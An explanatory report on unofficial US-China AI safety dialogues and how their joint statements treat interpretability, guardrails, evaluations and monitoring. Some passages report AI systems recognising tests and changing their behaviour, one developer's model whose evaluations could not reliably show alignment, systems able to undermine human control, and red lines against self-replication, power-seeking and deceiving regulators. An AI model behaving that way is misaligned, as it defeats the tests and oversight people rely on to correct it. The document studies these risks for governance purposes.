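# Interpretability, guardrails, evaluations and monitoring as areas for international cooperation on AI safety: what unofficial expert dialogues agree on

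## What is a track-two dialogue, and what are the four areas?

Since the late 2010s, scientists, former officials and policy researchers from the United States and China have met outside official channels to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence. Diplomats call such meetings track-two dialogues. Participants often name technical work that the two countries could do together, or at least coordinate, despite their rivalry. Four areas come up repeatedly: interpretability, which is research into what happens inside an AI model; guardrails, which keep a model from doing harm; evaluations, which test what a model can do; and monitoring, which means watching models in use.

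Not everyone accepts the list. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) judged evaluations harder for rivals to share than written safety protocols. They also note that some people see cooperation on AI with a rival as an unacceptable risk to national security. It is unclear how far the experts agree, and whether governments could act on what they agree on.

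The United States and China dominate the subject because they build most of the technology. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that, of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, the United States has roughly 75% and China roughly 15%. Singer (2026), who convenes track-two dialogues, thinks these two countries need to lay the foundation for a global conversation. Other countries also take part. Nine countries and the European Commission founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a group of government testing bodies that includes Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom but not China. All 193 UN member states had seats at a first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026.

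### Tracks one, 1.5 and two

Track one is ordinary diplomacy, in which governments talk to governments. In track 1.5, serving officials meet with outside experts but speak in a personal capacity. Track two includes no serving officials. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) uses these definitions and stresses that neither unofficial track carries the weight of a government meeting.

Unofficial dialogues are much older than concern about AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) guide *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* cites a US-China dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 as an example of track 1.5, and traces the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization to track-two talks. The closest precedent for the AI meetings is probably the Pugwash Conference, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema's *AI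 Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influencing several arms-control treaties and compares it to the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

A meeting in Beijing in October 2025 gives an idea of who goes. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led the American delegation, which included a private-equity adviser, an insurance executive and a Stanford scholar. Across the table sat professors, the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who also takes part in a separate dialogue on AI and national security between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. That dialogue had met 14 times between October 2019 and June 2026, by the count of Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and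 Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

Private foundations pay for much of this. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, which the two sides held in neutral countries. IDAIS is run by a non-profit, the Safe AI Forum. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* grant page shows $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, and Good Ventures lists two grants to the forum totalling $1,167,513, both recommended by Open Philanthropy, another funder.

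"Unofficial" means something slightly different on each side. In a prize essay for China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li points out that Chinese institutions in this field are closer to the state than their Western counterparts, so a Western participant may wonder whether a Chinese colleague is giving an independent view or one they were directed to give. If a Chinese expert is speaking with the government's position in mind, their agreement may be better evidence of what Beijing would accept, even if it is weaker evidence of what Chinese scientists think.

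The talks are private so that people can speak more freely. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy who joined several AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told NPR for *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that participants can be candid on sensitive issues and feel no need to reach a public consensus. Many meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP) runs its Asia-Pacific meetings this way. Governments also benefit. R. David Edelman, a former US official in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that they keep "total deniability" about whatever comes out of the talks.

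Privacy has drawbacks. Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, warns that either side can use these channels to collect intelligence or spread false information. A former senior US official, speaking anonymously in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), assumed that somebody at every meeting was assigned to collect information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because an intelligence report would get their message to Beijing faster. Outsiders can also rarely check what a dialogue achieved, and most of the evidence comes from people who were there.

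Some dialogues publish a joint text. The Beijing meeting of October 2025 produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which is a list of recommendations despite its title. The delegates wrote that both countries "should" start talks on interoperable methods of testing AI and promote red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system may have. They had no power to commit their governments, and the text sets up no body to check whether anyone follows the recommendations. The same is true of the IDAIS statements and the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that international experts drew up in 2025. Such a text can put on record that named people from both countries were willing to support the same wording, which officials can use as a starting point.

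### How an idea reaches a government

Participants pass on what was discussed through confidential briefings, memos, speeches and opinion articles, which USIP's specialists call "transfer" mechanisms. These can be quite informal. Before the 2024 meeting in Thailand, the American team met Pentagon officials to go over its plans, and had scheduled a second meeting for afterwards. One participant described debriefing old colleagues over a beer, and hoped that the Chinese side did much the same. This participant also thought that without the track-two talks, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Presidents Biden and Xi met in 2023, because officials needed time to grow comfortable with such a complicated subject.

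NPR reported two cases in which the link to official policy is easier to follow. In 2022 China broke off military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, said the American side used track-two dialogues to float ideas about how the talks could resume, at what level and on which topics. Officials then negotiated over those ideas in formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military dialogue at their 2023 summit in California. The US government used the experts to try out its own idea, presumably to learn how the other side would react before making an offer that Beijing could publicly refuse.

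In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who takes part in dialogues on military AI, told NPR that the agreement was possible only because of years of quiet track-two work on the subject. The timing gives his account some support. Seven months earlier, Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl had written in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the American and Chinese teams already agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision.

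That sequence is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it. Both governments may have had other reasons for accepting the principle, and they had met officially on AI in between, in May 2024. Shanahan also belongs to the process he credits, and Beran is the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several track-two dialogues. It seems safest to say that the experts had the wording ready when the leaders wanted it.

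The principle the leaders adopted was also narrow. Bucknall and colleagues say the agreement extends to keeping AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but NPR's account mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher who wrote with Xiao and colleagues, considers a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to work out red lines for particular steps in the chain of command. He suggests that track-two participants could begin discussing whether the principle should also cover other strategic weapons.

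Many ideas from these dialogues never reach governments. Li argues that the Americans who attend them and those who brief Congress on AI strategy work in largely separate professional worlds. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in economic talks at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NPR that track two can gain time and lay groundwork but needs some support from both governments to work. Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in May 2026 to start a new official dialogue on AI, but when Kennedy spoke that September, he still saw a lack of leadership.

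### The four areas in the life of one model

Terminology often causes confusion in these meetings. The delegates in Beijing noted that the Chinese term 安全 covers both "safety" and "security", which doesn't match American usage. Shanahan recalled that the two sides misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both published their definitions. An example helps distinguish the four technical areas. Suppose a company is building a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write, and operate software. The company plans to sell the model to the public as a research assistant, and it worries that somebody will use the model to make a dangerous pathogen.

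**Guardrails**, also called safeguards, can begin with the training text. A company might remove certain virology papers so that the model never learns the riskiest details. Later, people rate the model's answers, and the company trains it to give the kinds they prefer, including refusals of dangerous requests. Once the product is on sale, separate programs screen what users type and what the model writes back. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, explain that developers combine such measures because each one can fail. Skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past the safeguards then in use about half the time.

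**Interpretability** research studies why a model behaves as it does. Training produces many billions of numbers, the model's parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why the model refused a question about viruses. Researchers record the intermediate values the model computes while handling a request, look for patterns that go with a particular concept, then alter a pattern and see whether the answer changes. They might find that the model refuses because it has detected signs of danger in the request, or because it has detected signs of a test, which would be much less reassuring. This work can start once a model is partly trained and continue after release.

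An **evaluation** is a structured test, and the company would run its most important ones before launch. Biologists could measure what the model can do by asking it for help with each step of making a pathogen and scoring the answers against a limit fixed in advance. Another test might give the model a long task and some passwords it has no permission to use, to see what it tends to do when nobody intervenes. If guardrails make the model refuse every question, it gets a low score whether or not it knows the answers, so testers who want to measure the underlying ability often need a version that doesn't refuse.

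**Monitoring** mostly begins once the public can use the model. The company looks for accounts that keep rewording the same forbidden question, or for cases where the assistant does something on a user's computer that the user didn't request. It records these incidents and may report them to a regulator or to other developers. Monitoring overlaps with guardrails. For example, a filter that blocks a reply is a guardrail, but the log of what it blocked is part of monitoring. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly to include checks on hardware and on a model's internal computations, so a tool from interpretability research can also be used for monitoring. All of this depends on the company running the model on its own machines. If it releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, users can remove the filters, and the company can no longer see most of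 what they do.

### Working in step, working together, and checking

Cooperation in any of these areas could take two forms. Bucknall and colleagues use **coordination** for parties that acknowledge a shared view or pursue a common goal separately and in parallel, and **collaboration** for parties that do the work jointly, though they admit that scholars have not settled on these terms. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed shared aims for AI without taking on a joint project. The American and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they tested models together. For the imagined research assistant, American and Chinese testers could agree on what counts as dangerous help with a pathogen and then each test their own country's models. This would require far less of either side than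 having both teams test the same model together.

When the two sides work in parallel, each relies on what the other reports. **Verification** means checking that a claim is true without having to trust whoever makes it. The military dialogues ran into this problem of trust early. DefenseScoop's anonymous official described one role-play in which a weapon killed another country's pilot because its algorithm malfunctioned. Participants quickly saw that in a tense moment nobody would believe that explanation, even if it was true.

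An evaluator tries to find out something new about a model, such as what data its developers trained it on, whereas a verifier tries to confirm or refute an existing claim, such as that the developers used a particular dataset.

The claim can also be about very different things. Engineers have long used "verification" to mean showing that software has a certain property, sometimes by mathematical proof, though Bucknall and colleagues regard such proofs as far from adequate for language models. In arms control, it means checking whether a state is keeping an agreement, which for AI could involve checking where its data centres are or how much computing power went into a training run. The first kind of verification does not ensure the second, since a country could show beyond doubt that every model it has declared refuses to help with pathogens while training another that it has not declared.

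## What have the experts agreed on?

The statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are probably the clearest record of what Chinese and Western scientists are willing to sign together. Four people started the dialogues in 2023: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The group has met five times and issued a statement each time. In Singapore, a larger group of researchers has twice drawn up a list of technical problems that scientists should work on.

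Evaluations turn up throughout these documents. Interpretability is much harder to find, which casts some doubt on the usual list of four areas.

### The IDAIS statements

The first meeting took place over three days in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. More than 20 scientists and governance experts came from China, the United States, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe, and some of them signed the joint statement, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research.

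IDAIS (2023) mostly called for domestic regulation. It recommended that governments make developers register models above a certain capability, require independent audits of the most advanced ones, and track AI incidents. Developers would also have to give the authorities predictions of how their systems would behave in third-party evaluations and after release. This would be a demanding test of whether a company understands its own model, and it is the closest the statement comes to interpretability. The signatories complained that existing safety filters were easy to bypass, but they didn't propose a particular guardrail. Their most concrete request was that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and that governments fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion.

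In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and agreed on red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be capable of copying or improving itself unless people have expressly agreed to this and helped;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
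- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

Three of these five lines forbid abilities rather than actions, which suits evaluations because testers can look for an ability before a model has harmed anyone. The line on deception protects the tests themselves, because good results on the other four mean very little if a model can reliably fool its examiners. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are open to interpretation, and the signatories acknowledged that somebody still had to work out how to measure each line.

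The signatories wanted more investment in red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and in automated evaluations with human oversight. Developers would bear the burden of proof, which they could meet with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Countries would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard. The signatories also asked governments to register large models and training runs, but did not ask them to monitor models in use.

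Senior Chinese officials who met the scientists on the second day "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* by FAR.AI, a research organisation. The forum that hosts the dialogues was a FAR.AI project, so this account isn't neutral, and expressing enthusiasm in a private meeting doesn't commit the officials to anything.

The Venice meeting of September 2024 produced the most elaborate plan of the five. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) centres on a "safety assurance framework". Experts would first set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be getting close to a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, as engineers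 do in other safety-critical fields. The state could require independent experts to approve this case before the company trains the model further or releases it. After release, monitoring would continue through automated checks on the model's behaviour, central databases of incidents, and reports on where critical systems have come to depend on AI. Software would shut a model down safely if somebody ran it in conditions that the safety case didn't cover.

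The signatories wanted more than tests because, they said, testing provides only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. They asked for a quantitative safety case but did not specify how a developer would gain the necessary understanding, though their reasoning sounds like an argument for interpretability.

In Venice, the group also took up verification. The signatories wanted governments and philanthropists to fund research into methods for a state to check a developer's evaluation results, and to confirm that promised safeguards were in place, without exposing secrets. States might later use the same methods to check each other's claims. The signatories also wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together, and countries to recognise each other's assurance frameworks. They thought states should treat AI safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their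 competition over capabilities. Most later proposals for US-China technical work depend on that separation being possible.

Two versions of the Venice text are in circulation. In the one Noema printed, the research funds should eventually reach a third of AI research and development, whereas the other has only "a significant fraction". Noema's version also defines a safety case as a demonstration in a "transparent, explainable manner", while the other defines it as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. The participants seem to have agreed more easily on the direction than on the details.

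By July 2025, when the group met in Shanghai, the scientists had become more worried. As Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out, earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, while this one stressed that some existing systems already had both the ability and the tendency to undermine human control. (Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation, and its chief executive signed the statement.)

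IDAIS summarises the Shanghai statement as three requests. Governments should require developers to carry out rigorous evaluations and red-teaming, and to monitor advanced models before and after deployment. Countries should agree on global red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, rather than leaving companies to add safety at the end. The summary doesn't mention interpretability, even though the meeting was about AI deception and examining a model's internal workings seems an obvious way to detect it.

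The London meeting of April 2026 addressed a different danger, AI-enabled attacks that could harm whole societies, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories expected that people with very few resources would gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

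The London text contains the most detailed passage on guardrails in the series. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the wording in Chinese and English. The signatories called current safeguards "far from adequate" and asked developers to combine several kinds. Some are built into the model, such as filtering its training data and teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Others are added around it, such as classifiers that detect misuse and programmes that restrict the riskiest abilities to vetted users. For open-weight models, the signatories recommended removing the most dangerous biology from the training data, though they admitted that this would only slow the spread of such knowledge. They also asked developers to publish their filtering tools so that others could use them.

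On evaluations, the signatories wanted each leading AI power to build its own capacity to test models for cyberattack skills and for biological "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Governments and developers would agree on thresholds that trigger tests and a delayed release, and would write these into a legal compact because voluntary promises were not enough. Public authorities would get early access to models that might pose high biological risks, so that companies did not judge those risks alone. For monitoring, the signatories wanted governments and industry to share signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks, including across borders, and welcomed cooperation between developers and Interpol.

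The shift in focus from AI systems escaping control to people misusing them probably made agreement easier, because experts can worry about terrorists and criminals without accusing a rival government. A footnote to the London statement limits its concern to non-governmental actors. The shift also explains why guardrails got so much more space. They are an obvious defence against misuse, whereas the earlier fear of losing control had led the group to red lines and safety cases.

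Much of what the five statements propose is also domestic, such as registration, audits and testing capacity. Even the London signatories, who called for a common effort, wanted countries to develop separate evaluation programmes. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, this is mostly coordination. The statements propose joint work less often, for example in the Beijing proposals for visiting researchers and the Venice proposals for international teams to develop and stress-test verification methods. We therefore can't infer that a scientist who endorsed evaluations would want an American and a Chinese laboratory to test a model together.

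### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's organisers limited their project to technical research, excluding policy research. In April 2025, they brought scientists together at a first conference to identify priorities. The resulting text sorted these priorities into three groups: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. A second conference on 18 and 19 May 2026 led to a revised version that July.

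To write *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) began with research proposals from the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence survey that Bengio chairs, and from other attempts to set priorities. They sent a draft to a steering committee of 14 people and to everyone attending the conference, then revised it several times in response to written comments and discussions. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta alongside employees of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group, as well as staff of government AI safety bodies in Britain, Japan and South Korea. All of them contributed as individuals, so their participation doesn't mean that their employers agree with the document.

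This process is better at finding out what nobody strongly objects to than what people would put first, since the easiest response to a comment is often to add another item. The agenda singles out some priorities, but it also gives a long list of research for each of seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to child safety.

**Evaluations** have the strongest position. They take up most of the first of the four parts, which covers tests of a model's abilities and tendencies, field tests with human participants, assessments of whether humans might lose control, and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model. The writers regard risk assessment as an area of mutual interest in many cases, and think that better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within months. They acknowledge that the science is immature and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. Their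 examples suggest why the Beijing red lines need attention. They describe Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as increasingly capable of carrying out cyberattacks autonomously, which seems uncomfortably close to an ability that the Beijing signatories wanted no system to have.

The second part, on development, discusses **guardrails** throughout. It calls for better ways to filter training data, remove hazardous knowledge from models, resist attacks, and protect open-weight models from harmful retraining. It describes shared data filters as especially suitable for cooperation. Such filters are easy to pass on, and no developer gains from having child abuse material or instructions for biological weapons in its training data.

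The third and fourth parts both cover **monitoring**. The third, on control, includes watching a system while it runs and intervening when necessary. The fourth, on societal resilience, includes tracking AI in the wider world and responding to incidents.

That fourth part, on resilience, is the main change to the structure since 2025. The writers added it because incidents of misuse and malfunction had increased and they concluded that prevention would not be enough. It covers monitoring, ways to identify AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and ways to help society withstand failures, such as repairing vulnerable software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Open-weight models make resilience more urgent because their developers cannot recall them after release. The writers estimated that the best of these models were 3 to 12 months behind the leading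 closed ones.

**Interpretability** is mentioned but not prominent. It appears in the section on verification, a term used there in its engineering sense, as something that might help distinguish a mistaken model from a dishonest one by suggesting what the model internally treats as true.

The parts of the text most likely to reach a minister, the three urgent research priorities in the executive summary and the seven policy areas, do not mention interpretability. The closest they come is a request to keep models' "chains of thought", the steps a model writes out while working on a problem, honest and readable. Checking these steps involves reading what the model writes rather than examining its internal workings. Five other directions recur across every policy area: agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities for evaluations, safety within organisations, shared incident reports, and hardware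 that could let companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment.

Bengio and colleagues are optimistic that rivals can share all this. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but work together on safety information and standards. They name certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as suitable for cooperation. They cite Bucknall and colleagues in support, although Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations as harder to share than written protocols. Bengio and colleagues are also not entirely consistent about how much sharing would hurt a developer's competitive position. In the executive summary they exclude areas of sensitive intellectual property, but in their note for policymakers they write that agreeing on research and sharing much of the results would have "little to no competitive cost".

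A more practical companion report, published with the 2026 text, sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving them no more access than they need, keeping their actions traceable, and ensuring that people can interrupt them. For each principle, it describes the rules and guidance in jurisdictions including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. According to the report, some of the practices are mature enough to support common standards, while those for large groups of interacting agents are still at the research stage.

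### What the evidence can bear

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an official assessment of the evidence behind expert agreement. Twenty-nine national governments back the series, which recommends no policy. The reports help cooperation by giving officials who disagree about what to do a shared description of the problem.

The report describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for clear evidence, they may neglect a serious risk. The 2026 edition also documents models that can recognise a test and change their behaviour. In one case cited in the Singapore document, the testing organisation Apollo Research concluded that its evaluations of an Anthropic model could not provide reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it behaved as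 its developers intended. The methods used in the area with the most agreement therefore have some problems.

Open-weight models weaken both guardrails and monitoring, according to passages that China Daily quotes. This strengthens the case for cooperation, because every country has a reason to care about the safeguards on a model released elsewhere, but it also limits how much those safeguards can achieve.

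### How the areas compare

In the table, "called for" means that the text includes a specific request for somebody to do the work, and "mentioned" means that the subject comes up without one.

| Document | Interpretability | Guardrails | Evaluations | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Oxford, 2023 | Absent | Mentioned: filters are easy to bypass | Called for: independent audits | Called for: incident tracking |
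| IDAIS Beijing, 2024 | Absent | Mentioned: technical methods to enforce red lines | Called for: red-teaming, automated tests | Absent: registration only |
| IDAIS Venice, 2024 | Absent | Called for: automatic shutdown | Called for: regular tests, outside audits | Called for: incident databases, checks after release |
| IDAIS Shanghai, 2025 (IDAIS's summary) | Absent from the summary | Mentioned: safety by design preferred to later additions | Called for: evaluations, red-teaming | Called for: before and after deployment |
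| IDAIS London, 2026 | Absent | Called for: data filters, refusals, access controls | Called for: national testing capacity | Called for: misuse detection, shared threat indicators |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Called for: part of verification | Called for: data filters, open-weight protections | Called for: most of the first part | Called for: running systems and the wider world |

Evaluations come up most often, followed by monitoring. Guardrails appear throughout, but until London the signatories said little about which ones they wanted. Interpretability is clearly less prominent in the political statements than in the research agenda, where it still has only a modest place.

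One explanation is that these texts serve different purposes. A government can order a company to run a test or report an incident, but it can't order anyone to understand a neural network, because the necessary science doesn't exist yet. The IDAIS signatories may also have thought that asking for a third of research spending to go to safety covered interpretability. That would make the omission less significant, but the statements would still be poor evidence that Chinese and Western scientists regard interpretability as a priority for joint work.

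The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which comes from outside this group, is better evidence. The World AI Conference released it in Shanghai in July 2025, just after IDAIS met there. According to Concordia AI, the plan's safety proposals include greater investment in interpretability, shared testing platforms whose results countries would mutually recognise, and a global framework for exchanging information on threats. The conference has strong backing from the Chinese leadership, and Premier Li Qiang opened it, so interpretability is at least acceptable in a politically important Chinese text. But the plan was released under the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and it doesn't identify anyone who would carry it out.

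The number of documents also makes the agreement look broader than it is. All four founders of IDAIS sit on the Singapore steering committee. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which supplied much of the material for the Singapore agenda. Evaluations recur across these texts partly because the same scientists are repeating their view.

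## How widely is the agreement shared?

People who sign statements on AI safety have chosen to spend several days discussing it with foreign experts, so their agreement is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. The policies that governments and companies have published are better evidence, as are accounts from people who have negotiated with the other side.

### What governments and companies have written

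Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 policy and corporate documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They read the documents in the original languages and sorted the contents by risk and governance topic, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. For each topic, they rated how strongly the two countries' documents overlapped.

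Reliability and the transparency of algorithms were among the subjects with strong or moderate overlap. Interpretability, evaluations and adversarial testing (red-teaming) had only moderate overlap. That is less than the track-two statements would suggest for evaluations, but more for interpretability, which the IDAIS statements leave out. The overlap on transparency probably doesn't help interpretability much, because a company can comply with a transparency rule by telling customers how it ranks search results, which requires no research into neural networks.

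An earlier policy paper from the same project, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, offers four recommendations:

- The two governments should discuss national security issues, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping those capabilities from non-state actors.
- Governments and companies should explore technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing.
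- Industry groups should involve Chinese companies, particularly on content provenance, meaning ways to show where an image or text came from.
- Track-two dialogues should take up newer approaches to safety on which the two sides may already have some common ground.

Before making these recommendations, Siddiqui and colleagues excluded topics they judged too sensitive or too closely linked to existing tensions. This makes the list more practical, but the remaining topics were bound to look promising once the main disputes were removed. It is also hard to tell with this method whether governments share an aim or only a subject, since two governments can both write about reliability and want different things.

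The policy paper came out on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, so its American documents predate his second administration. American interest in evaluations seems to have continued since then. In June 2026 the administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that both emphasise evaluations of the most advanced models. She adds that they place the subject firmly within national security, which could make the tests harder to share with China.

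### What former negotiators expect

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, polled 13 people for a September 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Seven were former US officials with experience of official US-China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other six came from track-two dialogues and AI safety work. Each person rated 12 possible topics for a government dialogue from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance of real progress) and on value (the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

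Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they differed on whether it could work. The former officials put only two topics above 50% feasibility: nuclear risk, where Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement, and using new AI models to find and repair weaknesses in open-source software. The track-two group was more hopeful on nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

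When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the top four topics were AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and renewed talks on nuclear risk. Most of these are dangers, whereas interpretability, guardrails, evaluations and monitoring are ways of dealing with dangers. The two lists fit together reasonably well. A biosecurity control on a model is a guardrail, and governments that discuss AI-enabled weapons will eventually have to ask how each side tests for them. But a former official who would welcome talks about bioterrorism might not endorse sharing test methods with China.

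A poll of 13 people can show that experienced people hold a view, but not how common the view is. If one of the seven former officials had given a topic a 5 instead of a 1, the group's average would have risen by more than half a point. Even a unanimous answer would leave a lot of doubt, because if only 65% of all former officials held a view, seven picked at random would still all hold it about one time in twenty.

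Kimmel's samples weren't random. He recruited the former officials through his professional connections, and the track-two group through connections and referrals. A diplomat who has moved into AI safety probably knows colleagues who are friendlier to dialogue than most, so it isn't very surprising that they agreed cooperation is valuable. Their doubts about feasibility are more informative, though those doubts may come from watching earlier talks fail rather than from anything particular to AI. The poll also gives no evidence of how former Chinese officials would answer.

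Other former US officials see a different reason to talk. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported their view that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This case for dialogue requires no agreement on safety, and it is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a Brookings event in October 2026 at which James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now. His reasons were that the United States and China perceive the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, suggested technical exchanges on loss-of-control risks and on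 testing systems that change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Neither expected a broad agreement soon, though both were open to some technical work.

Several people who want talks also want to keep them narrow. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would limit the official dialogue to shared technical risks such as cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models.

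### Who signs, and who stays away

According to the lists of names on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, 21 of the 32 people who signed the Shanghai statement in 2025 had signed at least one earlier statement. Seven people signed all of the first four: the founders, the law and policy scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, and Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum.

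The group of participants has grown somewhat. The 11 newcomers in Shanghai included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the American company xAI. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has relied on "consistent teams" of experts (Brookings, 2025). Familiarity probably helps people speak frankly, but a team that has met for years becomes less typical of its members' professions.

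Many signatories were already worried about AI. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the first three IDAIS statements, also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and a statement on extinction risk. Gleave, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and the Chinese AI developer Tang Jie have each signed at least one IDAIS statement, and all three are among the first names on Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*.

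The research that might test the agreement from outside has links to the same circle, so it shouldn't count as fully independent confirmation. Saad Siddiqui, the lead author of the document comparison, works at the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. He also co-wrote the study with Bucknall on which technical areas rivals could cooperate on, and Kimmel took some of his poll topics from Siddiqui's work. These links don't make the findings wrong, and anyone can check the overlap in the policy documents.

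The signatories' employers may behave quite differently. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year. Chinese researchers were publishing about 60% more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. Scientists' interest in safety seems to be growing faster than companies' willingness to publish test results.

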